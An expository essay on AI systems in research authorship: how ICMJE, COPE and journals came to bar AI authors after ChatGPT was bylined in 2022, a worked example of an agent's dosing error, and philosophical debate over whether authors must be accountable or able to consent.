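# Authorship, responsibility and legal personhood when AI systems contribute to research

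## What authorship, responsibility and legal personhood each mean

Researchers use AI systems to search the literature, write code, analyse data, look for proofs and draft papers. Some of these systems, called AI research agents, carry out several stages of a project with little step-by-step instruction. Authorship concerns whose name goes on the resulting paper or proof, operational responsibility concerns who has to check it, and legal personhood limits who can be made to pay if it does harm.

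People often conflate these concepts. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on economies of AI research agents, endorses the rule that AI systems cannot be authors because they "cannot assume epistemic responsibility or legal liability". The rule may well be right, but these are separate grounds, since someone can be able to explain and defend a claim without being answerable for it in court, or the reverse.

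### What a byline is for

A byline author is whoever is listed as an author on a research output. A contributor is anyone or anything that did part of the work, so an AI system or a technician can be a contributor without being an author. Many journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* says that authorship confers credit, with academic, social and financial consequences, and implies responsibility and accountability for the published work. The ICMJE's four criteria link the two by requiring an author both to have contributed substantially and to have agreed to be accountable.

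For a reader who has doubts about a paper, accountability means knowing whom to ask. ICMJE therefore describes a corresponding author, one person who deals with the journal during review and should stay available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* gives accountability and transparency as the ultimate reason for identifying authors and contributors.

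A byline is a poor record of who did what. ICMJE concedes this, and some journals now print a statement of each person's contribution for that reason. Under ICMJE's rules, someone who only raised the money, provided general supervision or edited the English belongs in the acknowledgements, however useful the help was.

### The duty to supervise and check

Operational responsibility is the duty to set up, supervise, check and correct an AI system's work. The duty applies before anything goes wrong, and a person can hold it without being named as an author. For example, a laboratory manager who installs an AI research agent and decides which databases it may read shares this responsibility.

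ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* holds people "ultimately responsible" for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring its accuracy. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), a report from German research on the universe and matter, is more specific. Researchers must keep the ability to verify results, prompts and configurations belong in the research data, and a responsible person ensures that colleagues use the tools correctly and securely. The report also assigns that person the reputational consequences and legal liability, but a research community cannot decide by itself whom a court will order to pay.

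What counts as checking depends on the task. In a laboratory that uses robots, for example, a command log recording that 100 microlitres went into a tube is weaker evidence than a balance or flow sensor that confirms the transfer (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). For written work, Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which a researcher uses a model's output to decide what to claim or which source to trust. In cognitive delegation, the researcher should check sources, test the output or compare it with alternatives, but doesn't need to be able to redo the work from scratch.

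Mirończuk also insists that disclosing AI use is different from supervising it. A paper's disclosure statement records which AI tools the authors used and for what. "I used model X to suggest citations" identifies an activity but does not show whether anybody looked the citations up.

### What legal personhood settles

A legal person is a human or other entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and to sue or be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that most legal systems recognise two kinds. Natural persons have the status simply because they are human, while juridical persons are other entities to which the law grants certain rights and duties. Companies are the usual example of juridical persons, but Chesterman also lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) lists signing contracts, owning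 property and appearing in court as the practical powers at stake.

Legal personhood does not depend on intelligence, since a newborn baby is a legal person and cannot supervise anything. It is closer to a way of holding an entity to its obligations. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes roughly this view, describing personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". "Addressable" means that others can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it owes. People can identify and contact an AI system that has a name and an inbox, but the system has no money of its own to lose, and present law does not treat it as a person.

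### Answering, blame, sanction and liability

A good part of the confusion comes from the different senses of the word "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (a duty of his job), was responsible for the loss of the ship because he got drunk every night (a cause), and was, in the doctors' opinion, responsible for his actions (of sound mind). Hart counted liability as a further sense. An AI research agent can be responsible for an error in the causal sense, as a storm can be for a shipwreck, but that doesn't establish who had a duty or who must pay.

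Operational responsibility resembles the captain's duty of safety. Once something has gone wrong, four other things may follow, and each has its own conditions.

Answerability is being able to explain and defend the work, and being open to the demand to do so. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay in the philosophy of criminal law, gives the example of a driver who tells you that he hit your parked car and badly damaged it. You would not yet blame him, but you would expect an explanation, and could criticise him if he walked off with a shrug. Perhaps he swerved to avoid a small boy, which justifies what he did, or perhaps the steering failed on a car he had maintained well, which excuses it. Either way, he has admitted that the damage is his to explain. The essay adds that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people owe an explanation even for harm they caused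 by innocent accident. An author who did not know that an AI system had altered a figure therefore still owes readers an account of how the altered figure got into the paper.

On the usual analysis, which the essay sets out, moral blame requires control and knowledge as well as a causal contribution. If a child knocks me into your vase, or I could not have known that the vase stood behind the door, I helped to cause the breakage but am not to blame. Ignorance does not excuse me, though, if I ought to have found out.

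Professional sanctions come from within a person's own field. A journal may retract a paper, a university may dismiss a researcher, or a funder may refuse further grants. In *Project Rachel*, an experiment with an AI author, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) point out that existing frameworks assume that authors can accept corrections and bear professional consequences. They would distinguish entities that can contribute intellectually from those that can bear scholarly responsibility. The most serious sanctions usually follow research misconduct, which means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with the degree of fault the applicable rules require.

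Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. (The 2009 essay uses the word more broadly, for moral blame as well as criminal conviction.) People who are liable are not always to blame, and the law does not punish all blameworthy conduct. For some offences, such as letting polluting matter into controlled waters, people can be convicted even if they could not reasonably have known what was happening. A person who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is to blame for it but often guilty of no crime. The rules for compensation are different, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having made any mistake itself.

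### An example: the wrong dose

Suppose a university laboratory subscribes to a commercial AI research agent and uses it to review the dosing of a drug in children. The agent finds forty trials, extracts the doses, pools the results and drafts a paper. In one table it misreports a dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram as 5. Three people sign the paper: a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the agent's instructions, the head of the laboratory, and a paediatrician who read the draft to check that it made clinical sense. A journal publishes it, a hospital doctor relies on the table, and a child receives ten times the right dose.

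The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies an AI system, here the company that sells the agent. The operator is the person or organisation that uses the system for a particular piece of research, here the laboratory. The human authors are the three people on the byline. These roles can overlap. The postdoctoral researcher, for example, ran the agent on the laboratory's behalf and is also an author. The paediatrician is an author but never used the agent.

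The paper lists three people as authors and names the AI agent in its disclosure statement. The company that made the agent is not an author, although the agent did most of the work.

Somebody in the laboratory should have compared each dose in the draft with the trial report it came from. If the head of the laboratory gave that job to no one, the failure was as much in how the work was organised as in how it was checked. The paediatrician had a separate chance to catch the error, since a tenfold dose may look wrong to a specialist even without the sources. The developer never saw the paper, but it had a duty to test how often the agent misreads tables and to warn customers about it. Peer reviewers and the prescribing doctor might also have noticed the error, but their failure does not excuse the authors.

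The child's family could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. Usually they could not sue the laboratory either, because it is only a part of the university. The university, the company, the publisher, the hospital and each of the three authors are legal persons, so the family could sue any of them. On Chesterman's account, the law attributes an algorithm's mistake to the person or organisation that used it or on whose behalf it acted. That points to the operator's side, though a developer who sold an agent with a known defect might still be liable. To win, the family would have to establish a legal ground against each defendant, and the paper affected the child only through a doctor's own decision.

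If the postdoctoral researcher had checked every figure and the misprint had already been in the original trial report, the authors would still have to answer for the table and correct it, but they would have a good explanation and would probably not be blamed. If nobody had checked, they would not have that excuse, though an honest mistake is not automatically misconduct.

Or suppose the laboratory had listed only the agent on the byline. The duty to check and the list of possible defendants would be the same, but a pharmacist who noticed the error in the dose would have nobody to write to. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for unique identifiers for AI contributors, notes that when an AI-authored paper contains errors, there is no clear path to the responsible operator.

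### Separations older than AI

Well before AI systems wrote anything, a research paper could credit one person while others did the work or answered for it. The clearest example is authors who die before publication, since they are credited but can no longer answer questions about the paper. *Perish and publish*, a study that screened 2.6 million biomedical papers from 1990 to 2020, identified 1,439 dead authors with 5,477 papers published after their deaths. More than half of those papers were first submitted after the author had died. In one case before the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, an author had seen the accepted manuscript but died before signing the forms. The name stayed on the byline, and the author's widower signed the copyright agreement and the declaration of conflicts of interest.

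Large collaborations credit so many people that the byline no longer shows who did what. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint paper with 5,154 authors and nine pages of text. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) reports that the teams listed so many people because they saw no fair way to divide the credit. ATLAS (2020) explained that it lists its whole membership alphabetically, keeps people on the list for a year after they leave, and records who did a particular analysis in unpublished internal notes. Some bylines give only the group's name, such as "The ATLAS Collaboration" on *Electroweak, QCD and flavour physics studies with ATLAS data from Run 2* (2025).

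A guest author is named on a paper without having done enough of the work, and a ghost author does the work without being named. Early studies of the painkiller Vioxx had both. In 16 of 20, the lead author was an academic, while internal documents listed an employee of the manufacturer, Merck, as author of the first draft, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled surveys in which 26% of researchers thought that a paper of theirs had an honorary, or guest, co-author. The figure rose to 51% in surveys that compared co-authors' declared contributions with ICMJE's criteria. The surveys were of low quality, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap suggests that many researchers accept co-authors whom the criteria would exclude.

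Finally, a named author need not be a real person. The French academic collective RogueESR invented the researcher Camille Noûs in 2020 to protest against individualism in research and the way institutions assess research. By 2021 the name had appeared on 180 journal papers. Critics objected that Noûs could not take responsibility for the results, and that some researchers had added the name without telling editors it was fictitious.

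### Four questions to ask of any case

The same four questions apply to these older cases and to work done with AI.

1. **Whose name went on the output?** The byline gives the answer, even when the name belongs to a group or a fiction.
2. **Who did the work?** Contribution statements and disclosure statements help here, and drafts and system logs are often better evidence. The answer may include an AI system.
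3. **Who must answer for it?** This means whoever owes an explanation and a correction. An operator can owe both without being on the byline.
4. **Who can be held liable?** Only a legal person can, and only where some rule of law attaches a duty or a penalty to what happened.

Many of the early Vioxx studies named an academic as author, although a Merck employee had written them with others. The academic who signed a paper would be responsible for it, and Merck was the legal person that patients sued.

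## ChatGPT on bylines and the rule that followed

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks researchers were naming it as an author, and the World Economic Forum, in *Why Scientists Are Unhappy With ChatGPT As Research Paper Author*, counted at least four such papers. Publishers responded early in 2023 by refusing to accept AI systems as authors. That rule has held, and journals now differ mostly in what they require authors to disclose.

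### Three papers from December 2022

On 16 December 2022 the Elsevier journal *Nurse Education in Practice* published an editorial online about whether AI platforms would help or harm nursing education. *Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education* (O'Connor, 2022) listed Siobhan O'Connor, of the University of Manchester, as first author and ChatGPT as second, with OpenAI's street address in San Francisco as ChatGPT's affiliation.

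Seven weeks later, the journal removed ChatGPT from the byline through O'Connor's *Corrigendum to "Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education"* (2023), which went online on 6 February. According to the wording reproduced in iLovePhD's blog post *Correction*, O'Connor had become aware that ChatGPT did not qualify as an author under the journal's guide and Elsevier's ethics policies. The journal moved ChatGPT to the acknowledgements, which credit it with "a substantial contribution to the writing of the paper". O'Connor had reviewed and edited the text and took full responsibility for it.

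The corrigendum reports no mistake in the editorial's text. It changed who was credited, but O'Connor was responsible for the text both before and after. PubMed now lists O'Connor as the sole author, while ScholarHub, a Vietnamese index, still lists a co-author with "ChatGPT" as both first name and surname.

*Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2022) tested the chatbot on sample questions from the US medical licensing examination. The preprint, posted before peer review on 21 December 2022, listed ChatGPT as the third of twelve authors. *PLOS Digital Health* published the final version in February 2023 with only the eleven people on the byline, though the preprint still lists all twelve names.

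Alex Zhavoronkov, of the company Insilico Medicine, was the most deliberate about listing ChatGPT as an author. For *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager* (Zhavoronkov, 2022), he gave ChatGPT a single instruction to argue that taking rapamycin, a drug that extends life in some animals, may be better than not taking it, using Pascal's argument for believing in God as a model. The answer makes up most of the article. When Zhavoronkov asked about co-authorship, ChatGPT produced several arguments against it. He listed it anyway "to set a precedent", after contacting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who did not object. The journal *Oncoscience* printed this explanation with the article, and it remains in the archived copy. One archive record names only Zhavoronkov as author but keeps OpenAI as a second affiliation, not linked to any author.

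### The four ICMJE criteria, applied to a chatbot

ICMJE requires an author to meet all four of these criteria:

1. The author made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. The author drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. The author gave final approval to the version for publication.
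4. The author agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to see that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A chatbot can fail an authorship criterion because it lacks an ability that a better system might have. It can also fail because it lacks standing, which means that even if it produces the right words, they don't bind anyone.

The first criterion is about ability, and ChatGPT did little in December 2022 that would meet it. O'Connor's corrigendum credits it with writing, which belongs under the second criterion, so on that description a human in its place would also have failed the first. Zhavoronkov's article has no data, and Zhavoronkov chose the subject and the comparison with Pascal. But an AI research agent that designs and runs an analysis makes the kind of contribution the criterion lists, so the case for refusing AI systems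 authorship on this criterion gets weaker each year.

On a plain reading, ChatGPT met the second criterion, which requires drafting or critical review, because it drafted most of the rapamycin article.

ChatGPT's approval means little under the third criterion, final approval, mainly because it had no power to refuse. A human co-author who argued against being on the byline could have kept their name off the paper, but Zhavoronkov was free to ignore ChatGPT's arguments. A chatbot's yes or no can also depend on how the user words the question. Zhavoronkov did get an answer from Altman, who could have refused, but ICMJE has no procedure for a manufacturer to approve a manuscript on behalf of its product.

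The fourth criterion requires an author to be able to investigate doubtful results and to agree to be accountable. The ChatGPT of 2022 could not go back to a laboratory's data files or explain a sentence it had written in somebody else's conversation, but an agent that keeps logs and can rerun its own code could do much of this work. An agent can also print "I agree to be accountable", but it lacks the standing to make that commitment because, however capable it is, it has no job or grant to lose if it breaks its word.

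According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, chatbots should not be authors because they "cannot be responsible" for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. This could mean that chatbots are unable to check the work or that nobody can hold them accountable for it, and ICMJE's explanation doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

### The first statements, early 2023

*Nature* and its publisher, Springer Nature, set out two rules in an editorial on 24 January 2023. Telangana Today's *ChatGPT can't be credited as an author on research paper* (2023) reported that they would not accept a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, as a credited author. Researchers who used one should also document it in the methods or acknowledgements. UC Merced's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI* quotes the policy wording that such models "do not currently satisfy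 our authorship criteria". The word "currently" seems to allow for a later change, but *Nature*'s stated reason is accountability, which a better model would not obviously provide.

The *Science* journals were stricter. *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023) reported that their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, ruled out AI authors and AI-generated text, figures and images, except for data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI to study. NIEHS, a US government health institute, quotes the policy as saying, "A violation of this policy constitutes scientific misconduct." The ban on text lasted about ten months. In November 2023 the journals began to allow AI-written text and figures if authors acknowledge and explain them, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). They still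 did not allow AI authors.

Elsevier had taken a middle position from the start. Its rule, which Sankaran quotes, let authors use AI to improve readability and language, but not to interpret data or draw scientific conclusions.

COPE published its position on 13 February, a week after O'Connor's corrigendum. COPE (2023) gives two grounds for refusing AI authors: AI tools cannot take responsibility for the work, and "as non-legal entities" they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The second ground is purely about legal standing. The rapamycin article, for example, declares that the "authors", in the plural, have no conflicts of interest, yet one of them was a commercial product, and the abstract presents the article as a demonstration of that product's potential. An OpenAI employee listed as an author would have been expected to declare their employment.

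COPE also holds human authors fully responsible for whatever an AI tool produced and "thus liable for any breach of publication ethics". Liability here means professional sanctions such as retraction, not damages.

### What Section V adds

In January 2026, ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI and gave it a separate section, Section V (ICMJE, 2026). Section V keeps the ban on AI authors and goes further on disclosure, citation and penalties than COPE did in 2023.

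COPE had asked authors to describe their use of AI in the methods section or somewhere similar. ICMJE wants journals to require disclosure at submission, in both the cover letter and the paper, so that the editor knows about it before choosing reviewers. Authors should say which tool they used and for what purpose. ICMJE also wants reviewers and editors to disclose their use of AI, and tells them not to upload a manuscript to an AI system that may not keep it confidential unless the authors explicitly permit it.

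Under the citation rules, authors should not cite an AI system as an author or reference AI-generated material as a primary source. Suppose a chatbot produces the claim that a disease affects one child in 2,000. The author has to find the survey behind the figure and cite that, and should remove the figure if no survey turns up. Without these rules, authors who could no longer list a chatbot on the byline could still cite it as an authority. Researchers who study chatbots still have to quote them. Kung and colleagues published ChatGPT's raw answers with their paper as data about ChatGPT, not as evidence about medicine.

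ICMJE warns that nondisclosure "may require corrective action and may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", which is much softer than the *Science* policy of January 2023. A correction would presumably be enough if an author forgot to disclose that a chatbot had tidied the abstract. An author who hides the fact that an AI system made up the data has committed misconduct whatever the disclosure rule, because fabrication is already misconduct. It is harder to judge an author who conceals that a chatbot wrote the whole discussion section, if everything in it is true. ICMJE does not settle whether this is misconduct, and the answer will depend on the applicable misconduct rules.

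Editors also have trouble finding out whether authors used AI. *Disclosure is not documentation* (2026), a review of disclosure rules, repeats a warning that AI detectors are inaccurate and possibly biased, and that editors should not base a misconduct decision on them alone. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* does not let its referees and editors use detectors at all. Its October 2026 policy forbids them to share manuscripts with any AI system, explicitly including Pangram, a detector of AI-written text (BJPS, 2026). Enforcement therefore relies heavily on authors admitting that they used AI.

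### What publishers require now

Surveys of journals' AI policies have found near-unanimous agreement that AI cannot be an author. All 97 journals with AI rules in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* bar AI authors, as do 58 of the 60 in *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing*. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found the same rule at 78 of 84 journals, and the other six did not state a position. The share was lower, at 22 of 29, in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, a survey of orthopaedic and general medical journals. Some journals that seem to lack a rule may have one published elsewhere. One journal in that last survey had a detailed AI policy on its publisher's website but none in its own guidelines.

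The rules spread quickly, though perhaps less quickly than people think. *Where do I submit my next paper?* summarises a 2023 analysis that found guidance on generative AI at 87% of the top 100 journals and 24% of the top 100 publishers. The orthopaedic survey found a policy at 91% of journals, but it compares this with the 24% as if that figure also described journals, which makes the growth look much steeper than it was.

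Publishers' reasons for the rule vary more than the rule itself. Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* found that every policy it studied relied on a definition of authors as people who have integrity, can take responsibility for accuracy and can be held accountable for their decisions. Cambridge University Press's *Preparing your materials* cites only accountability. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the science communication journal JCOM, gives the legal reason that tools "are not legal entities capable of taking responsibility". BJPS bases its whole policy partly on precaution and partly on a view of philosophy as something done "by persons, for persons", with understanding as its aim. That last reason would still apply to a more capable system, unless philosophers came to regard it as a person.

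An author who writes a paper in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it into English would have to disclose this at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) but not at JCOM. JCOM asks for disclosure when AI creates text or figures or checks analyses, but exempts translation, spelling and grammar. Polar Research, in *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, exempts copyediting, which includes making human-written text more concise, but does not mention translation in its exemption. The JCI and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now require an AI disclosure statement in every paper they publish. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, explain that the statement must say which tools performed which tasks, and they include translation among those tasks. They also promise that authors will suffer no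 "penalty" for using AI. ICMJE asks about any AI-assisted technology used "in the production of submitted work" and makes no exception in Section V for help with language.

PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS Medicine*, has also updated its policies. Routledge (2026) explained them on 2 December, on behalf of the journal's staff editors, in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. Companies that advise authors describe the PLOS rule differently. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* quotes a broad version that requires authors to report AI contributions to a study or to an article's contents in a dedicated part of the methods, or in the acknowledgements if the article has no methods section. Enago takes this to cover translation. Manusights describes a narrower duty to disclose AI use that generates or revises content, with an exemption for improvements to spelling and grammar.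 The two guides may reflect the policy at different dates.

Journals also disagree about where the disclosure should go. In the orthopaedic survey, 11 journals wanted it in the methods and 4 in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places. Journals also differ on what authors may do with AI. Among neurology journals, 37 allow AI-generated images and 39 prohibit them, whereas 50 endocrinology journals allow them and 5 do not. Most endocrinology journals let authors write with AI, yet 38 of the 84 prohibit "content generation", so an author could reasonably be unsure how the two differ.

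### Developers, and operators who are not authors

ICMJE addresses its Section V principles to authors, reviewers, editors and publishers, but not to developers. COPE's statement doesn't mention developers either.

All three December 2022 papers gave OpenAI as ChatGPT's affiliation. Editors use a human author's affiliation to identify which institution to contact if someone alleges misconduct. When journals took ChatGPT off their bylines, they also removed the only mention of its developer among the authors and affiliations, and they gave the developer no other role. Neither ICMJE nor COPE asks developers to tell researchers how often their models invent references, to keep old versions available so that others can repeat an analysis, or to alert journals when they discover a fault that may have affected published papers. Journals have little power over a company that submits no manuscripts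 to them. They could still ask authors to prefer tools whose developers do these things, but Section V contains no such request.

Operators who are not authors are in a different position because they are often the authors' close colleagues. Suppose that, in the wrong-dose case, a technician in the university's data office had run the agent and sent the finished tables to the three authors. ICMJE says that "humans are responsible" for material produced with AI, but the duties it lists, such as reviewing the output and checking for plagiarism, fall on authors. If the technician had chosen a setting that made the agent misread decimal points, the authors would have to answer for the error.

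The disclosure statement would not reveal the technician's part. ICMJE asks which tool the authors used and why, COPE asks which tool and how, and the JCI asks which tools and for which tasks, but none of them asks who ran the tool. The authors could thank the technician in the acknowledgements, but that would not oblige the technician to check the output or keep the logs. A pharmacist who wrote to the corresponding author about the dose would reach someone who had never seen the agent's instructions.

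## Must an author be able to answer for the work?

Publishers give various reasons for keeping AI systems off bylines, but almost all of them mention accountability. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody should be an author of a paper unless others can hold them accountable for it.
2. Others cannot hold an AI system accountable for a paper.
3. Therefore, an AI system should not be an author of a paper.

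The argument that AI systems cannot be authors, because authors must be accountable and AI systems are not, works only if "accountable" means the same thing in both premises. It might mean being able to explain the work, deserving blame for its faults, or having something to lose if it is wrong. It might also cover the whole paper or only one's own part. A more demanding meaning makes it easier to show that AI systems are not accountable, but harder to insist that authors must be, because many human authors would not meet it either.

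### Can an AI system be accountable?

In *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), who edit bioethics and humanities journals, allow that generative AI may have some aspects of accountability, such as being able to explain how an article came about. But they say it lacks moral responsibility, because only persons can have that.

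Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, apply this to systems that carry out research themselves. (Resnik and Hosseini also worked on the editors' statement.) On their analysis, you are morally responsible for something only if you helped to cause it, you had a relevant duty, and you are a moral agent, someone who can act on moral choices. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the breakage but is not a moral agent, so the parent, who should have been watching, is responsible. Likewise, an AI research agent that garbles a table has caused the error but is not a moral agent, so the scientist who ran it is responsible.

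Resnik and colleagues hold that a moral agent understands its duties and has an inner motivation to follow them. They see too little evidence that current AI systems meet the requirements for this, which in their view include a body, consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They admit that the question is controversial and that some philosophers require less. They also accept that a future system might qualify, but don't think this should affect how we treat present ones, just as an eight-year-old cannot vote today even though they will probably be an adult in ten years.

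The standard argument does not need most of this philosophy of mind. An AI agent has no job or grant to lose, whether or not it is conscious. That is enough to make the premise true for now, but institutions could make it false by giving AI systems something to lose.

Kaebnick and colleagues raise a different worry, that the argument may settle the matter by "sheer stipulation". Under it, only members of the moral community could be authors, even if AI one day wrote as well as people do. Kaebnick and colleagues defend the stipulation on the grounds that their journals exist partly to foster a community of people who think responsibly about ethics in health care, not merely to generate publishable papers. This is a good reason for a bioethics journal, but it is less persuasive for a journal of crystal structures, whose readers mostly want the structures. Resnik and colleagues would disagree,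 because they think all scientific communities depend on members who share values and agree to abide by them.

### Must every author be accountable?

The philosopher Levy (2024) argues against the other premise, that authorship requires responsibility, in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. He takes COPE's phrase "take responsibility" to mean being answerable for a paper, which requires being in a position to assert its conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. He agrees that AI systems cannot do this, but argues that many human authors can't either. For example, someone may analyse the data for a paper without understanding the hypothesis well.

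Levy also argues that in large collaborations, often not even the lead author can answer for the paper. Nobody understands both the overall argument and every part that supports it, and nobody could verify that all the data were sound. Some sciences also rely on models developed over so long a period that no one can now reconstruct how they took their current form. AI systems also do work that would earn a human co-authorship at some journals, such as raising objections to a draft argument and then rebutting them. If journals credit people who cannot answer for a paper, refusing to credit an AI system on that ground seems arbitrary.

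Researchers seem to apply authorship criteria loosely. *In Reply to Ross and Bibler Zaidi* reports a survey in which more than half of the respondents acknowledged that authors on recent papers did not meet ICMJE's criteria. Widespread violations alone would not refute the rule, but Levy makes the stronger point that in some collaborations nobody could comply with it.

Levy considers whether ICMJE's accountability criterion might require only that an author be able to get questions about the paper investigated. He finds this too weak, since a research coordinator who had no part in the research could do it. But as Levy notes, an author must meet all four ICMJE criteria. The coordinator would already fail the first, which requires a substantial contribution, so the accountability criterion does not need to exclude coordinators.

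He ends with three options:

- **Drop accountability.** Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author. Journals might then have to accept that some AI systems already qualify.
- **Apply it strictly.** Only people who can vouch for the whole paper are authors, and other contributors receive a lesser status that Levy calls "authorship-lite". Many large papers would have no authors at all.
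- **Apply it locally.** Each author makes a significant intellectual contribution and is accountable for that contribution alone.

Levy describes local accountability as the least revisionary option. Under it, AI systems still cannot be authors, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own part. So his argument is compatible with the present ban, despite the article's title. It defeats only the version of the premise that requires every author to answer for the whole work.

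Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied in the same journal that local accountability is what ICMJE's rule means on a reasonable reading. On that reading, authors answer for the parts they are competent to judge, and if they suspect a problem elsewhere in the paper, they must speak up and help get it investigated. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) similarly accepts that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for the whole paper, but calls for each author to remain accountable for their own contribution and for at least one person to be responsible for the whole.

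Resnik and colleagues answer Levy more directly. They argue that someone must be responsible if data turn out to be irreproducible or images look fabricated, especially when a new medical product depends on the results. This is true, but it shows only that every paper needs a responsible person, not that every author must be one. A paper written by ten accountable people and one AI system would meet that requirement.

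Ruling out such a byline requires the further principle, which Kiermer and colleagues defend, that credit and accountability are inseparable for each author. They use it to explain what is wrong with guest authors, who take credit without being accountable, and with ghost authors, who can't be held to account because their role is hidden. It is less clear that the principle should apply to an AI system if a human has agreed to answer for its part. Perhaps the best reason to apply it is that readers assume everyone named on the byline vouches for the work. If an AI system's name needed a note explaining that somebody else vouches for its part, researchers might as well list the system as a contributor in that note and leave it off the byline.

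### A paper with a thousand authors

Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* mentions a 2015 paper with 1,014 authors, hundreds of them undergraduates. Suppose that nobody listed on such a paper can defend all of it, and that an AI agent did the same amount and kind of work as one of the students.

If every author had to answer for the whole paper, it would have no authors, however good the research was. If contribution were enough, the agent would become the 1,015th author. Under local accountability, the students who can explain what they did would remain authors and the agent would not. The students, unlike the agent, have a duty to explain their work, and others can criticise them for refusing. Their explanations would not always be better, since an agent with complete logs might describe its work more fully than a student who graduated three years ago.

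But holding authors accountable only for their own parts leaves a gap. If two groups number the same samples differently and the combined analysis mixes them up, each group can honestly defend its own part even though the paper is wrong. So Kiermer and colleagues also want somebody to be responsible for the whole paper.

That person cannot reasonably take the blame for everything. Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, argue that when a paper turns out to be fraudulent, it is unreasonable to hold each author, or any one author, morally responsible for all of it. They prefer to specify who is responsible for which tasks. One task could be to find out what went wrong and correct the record. If a student had invented results, the lead author would have to do this, but would deserve blame only for neglecting checks they should have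 made. If the agent had invented them, there would be no student to blame, and people would look instead at whoever supervised the agent.

### COPE's legal reason

COPE's other reason is that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage licences because they are not legal entities. Publishers have adopted similar reasoning. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* examined the rules of four publishers and traced them to frameworks that treat the capacity to manage legal and ethical obligations as part of authorship.

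For copyright and licences, answering for the work seems to be a matter of who signs the forms. In one COPE case, an author died before signing them, the widower signed instead, and the author's name stayed on the byline. Being able to sign doesn't make anyone an author either. A drug company that only paid for a trial can sign a licence and declare its interests, but that would not entitle it to a place on the byline.

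Conflicts of interest are more closely connected to authorship, because readers use the declaration to decide how far to trust a paper. But a human author can supply the information they need. The declaration could state who developed the AI system and whether the developer stands to gain from the result or gave the researchers money or free access. The system's own assurance that it had no conflicts would be much less useful to readers.

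A change in the law could also affect one of COPE's two reasons without affecting the other. If a legislature made an AI system a legal person, the system could perhaps hold a licence, but it would be no better able to answer for a paper than before. Resnik and colleagues likewise think that legal status would not be enough for authorship.

### Consent

AI systems seem to lack more than accountability. Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025) collected researchers' reactions to the conference. In it, Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra named four "corners" of authorship: contribution, integrity, accountability and consent. He thinks AI lacks the will or agency to consent.

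Consent is a separate requirement. If I add a cardiologist to my paper without asking her, I have wronged her even if she can defend it. A guest author, by contrast, has agreed to be named on a paper they cannot defend.

Resnik and colleagues hold that valid consent requires an autonomous moral agent who can make informed choices based on their own values and preferences. They argue against AI authorship on the basis of two separate requirements, consent and accountability, but both arguments depend on the claim that AI systems are not moral agents. Anyone who rejects that claim will probably find neither argument convincing.

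Requiring an author's consent partly protects people from having their names attached to claims they reject. An AI system without preferences doesn't need this protection, so naming it without permission does it no wrong. If it does have preferences, one could ask it. Habgood-Coote mentions a paper that includes interviews with several bonobos and lists them as authors. Bonobos certainly have preferences, but presumably none about publishing.

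By consenting, an author also assures readers that they have seen the final version and stand by it. This is a better reason to exclude AI systems, because a chatbot that approves a manuscript on request provides no such assurance. The rule has exceptions even among people, since authors who died before submission cannot have approved the published text. But their colleagues may know what they thought of the work, and surviving co-authors can vouch for the final version.

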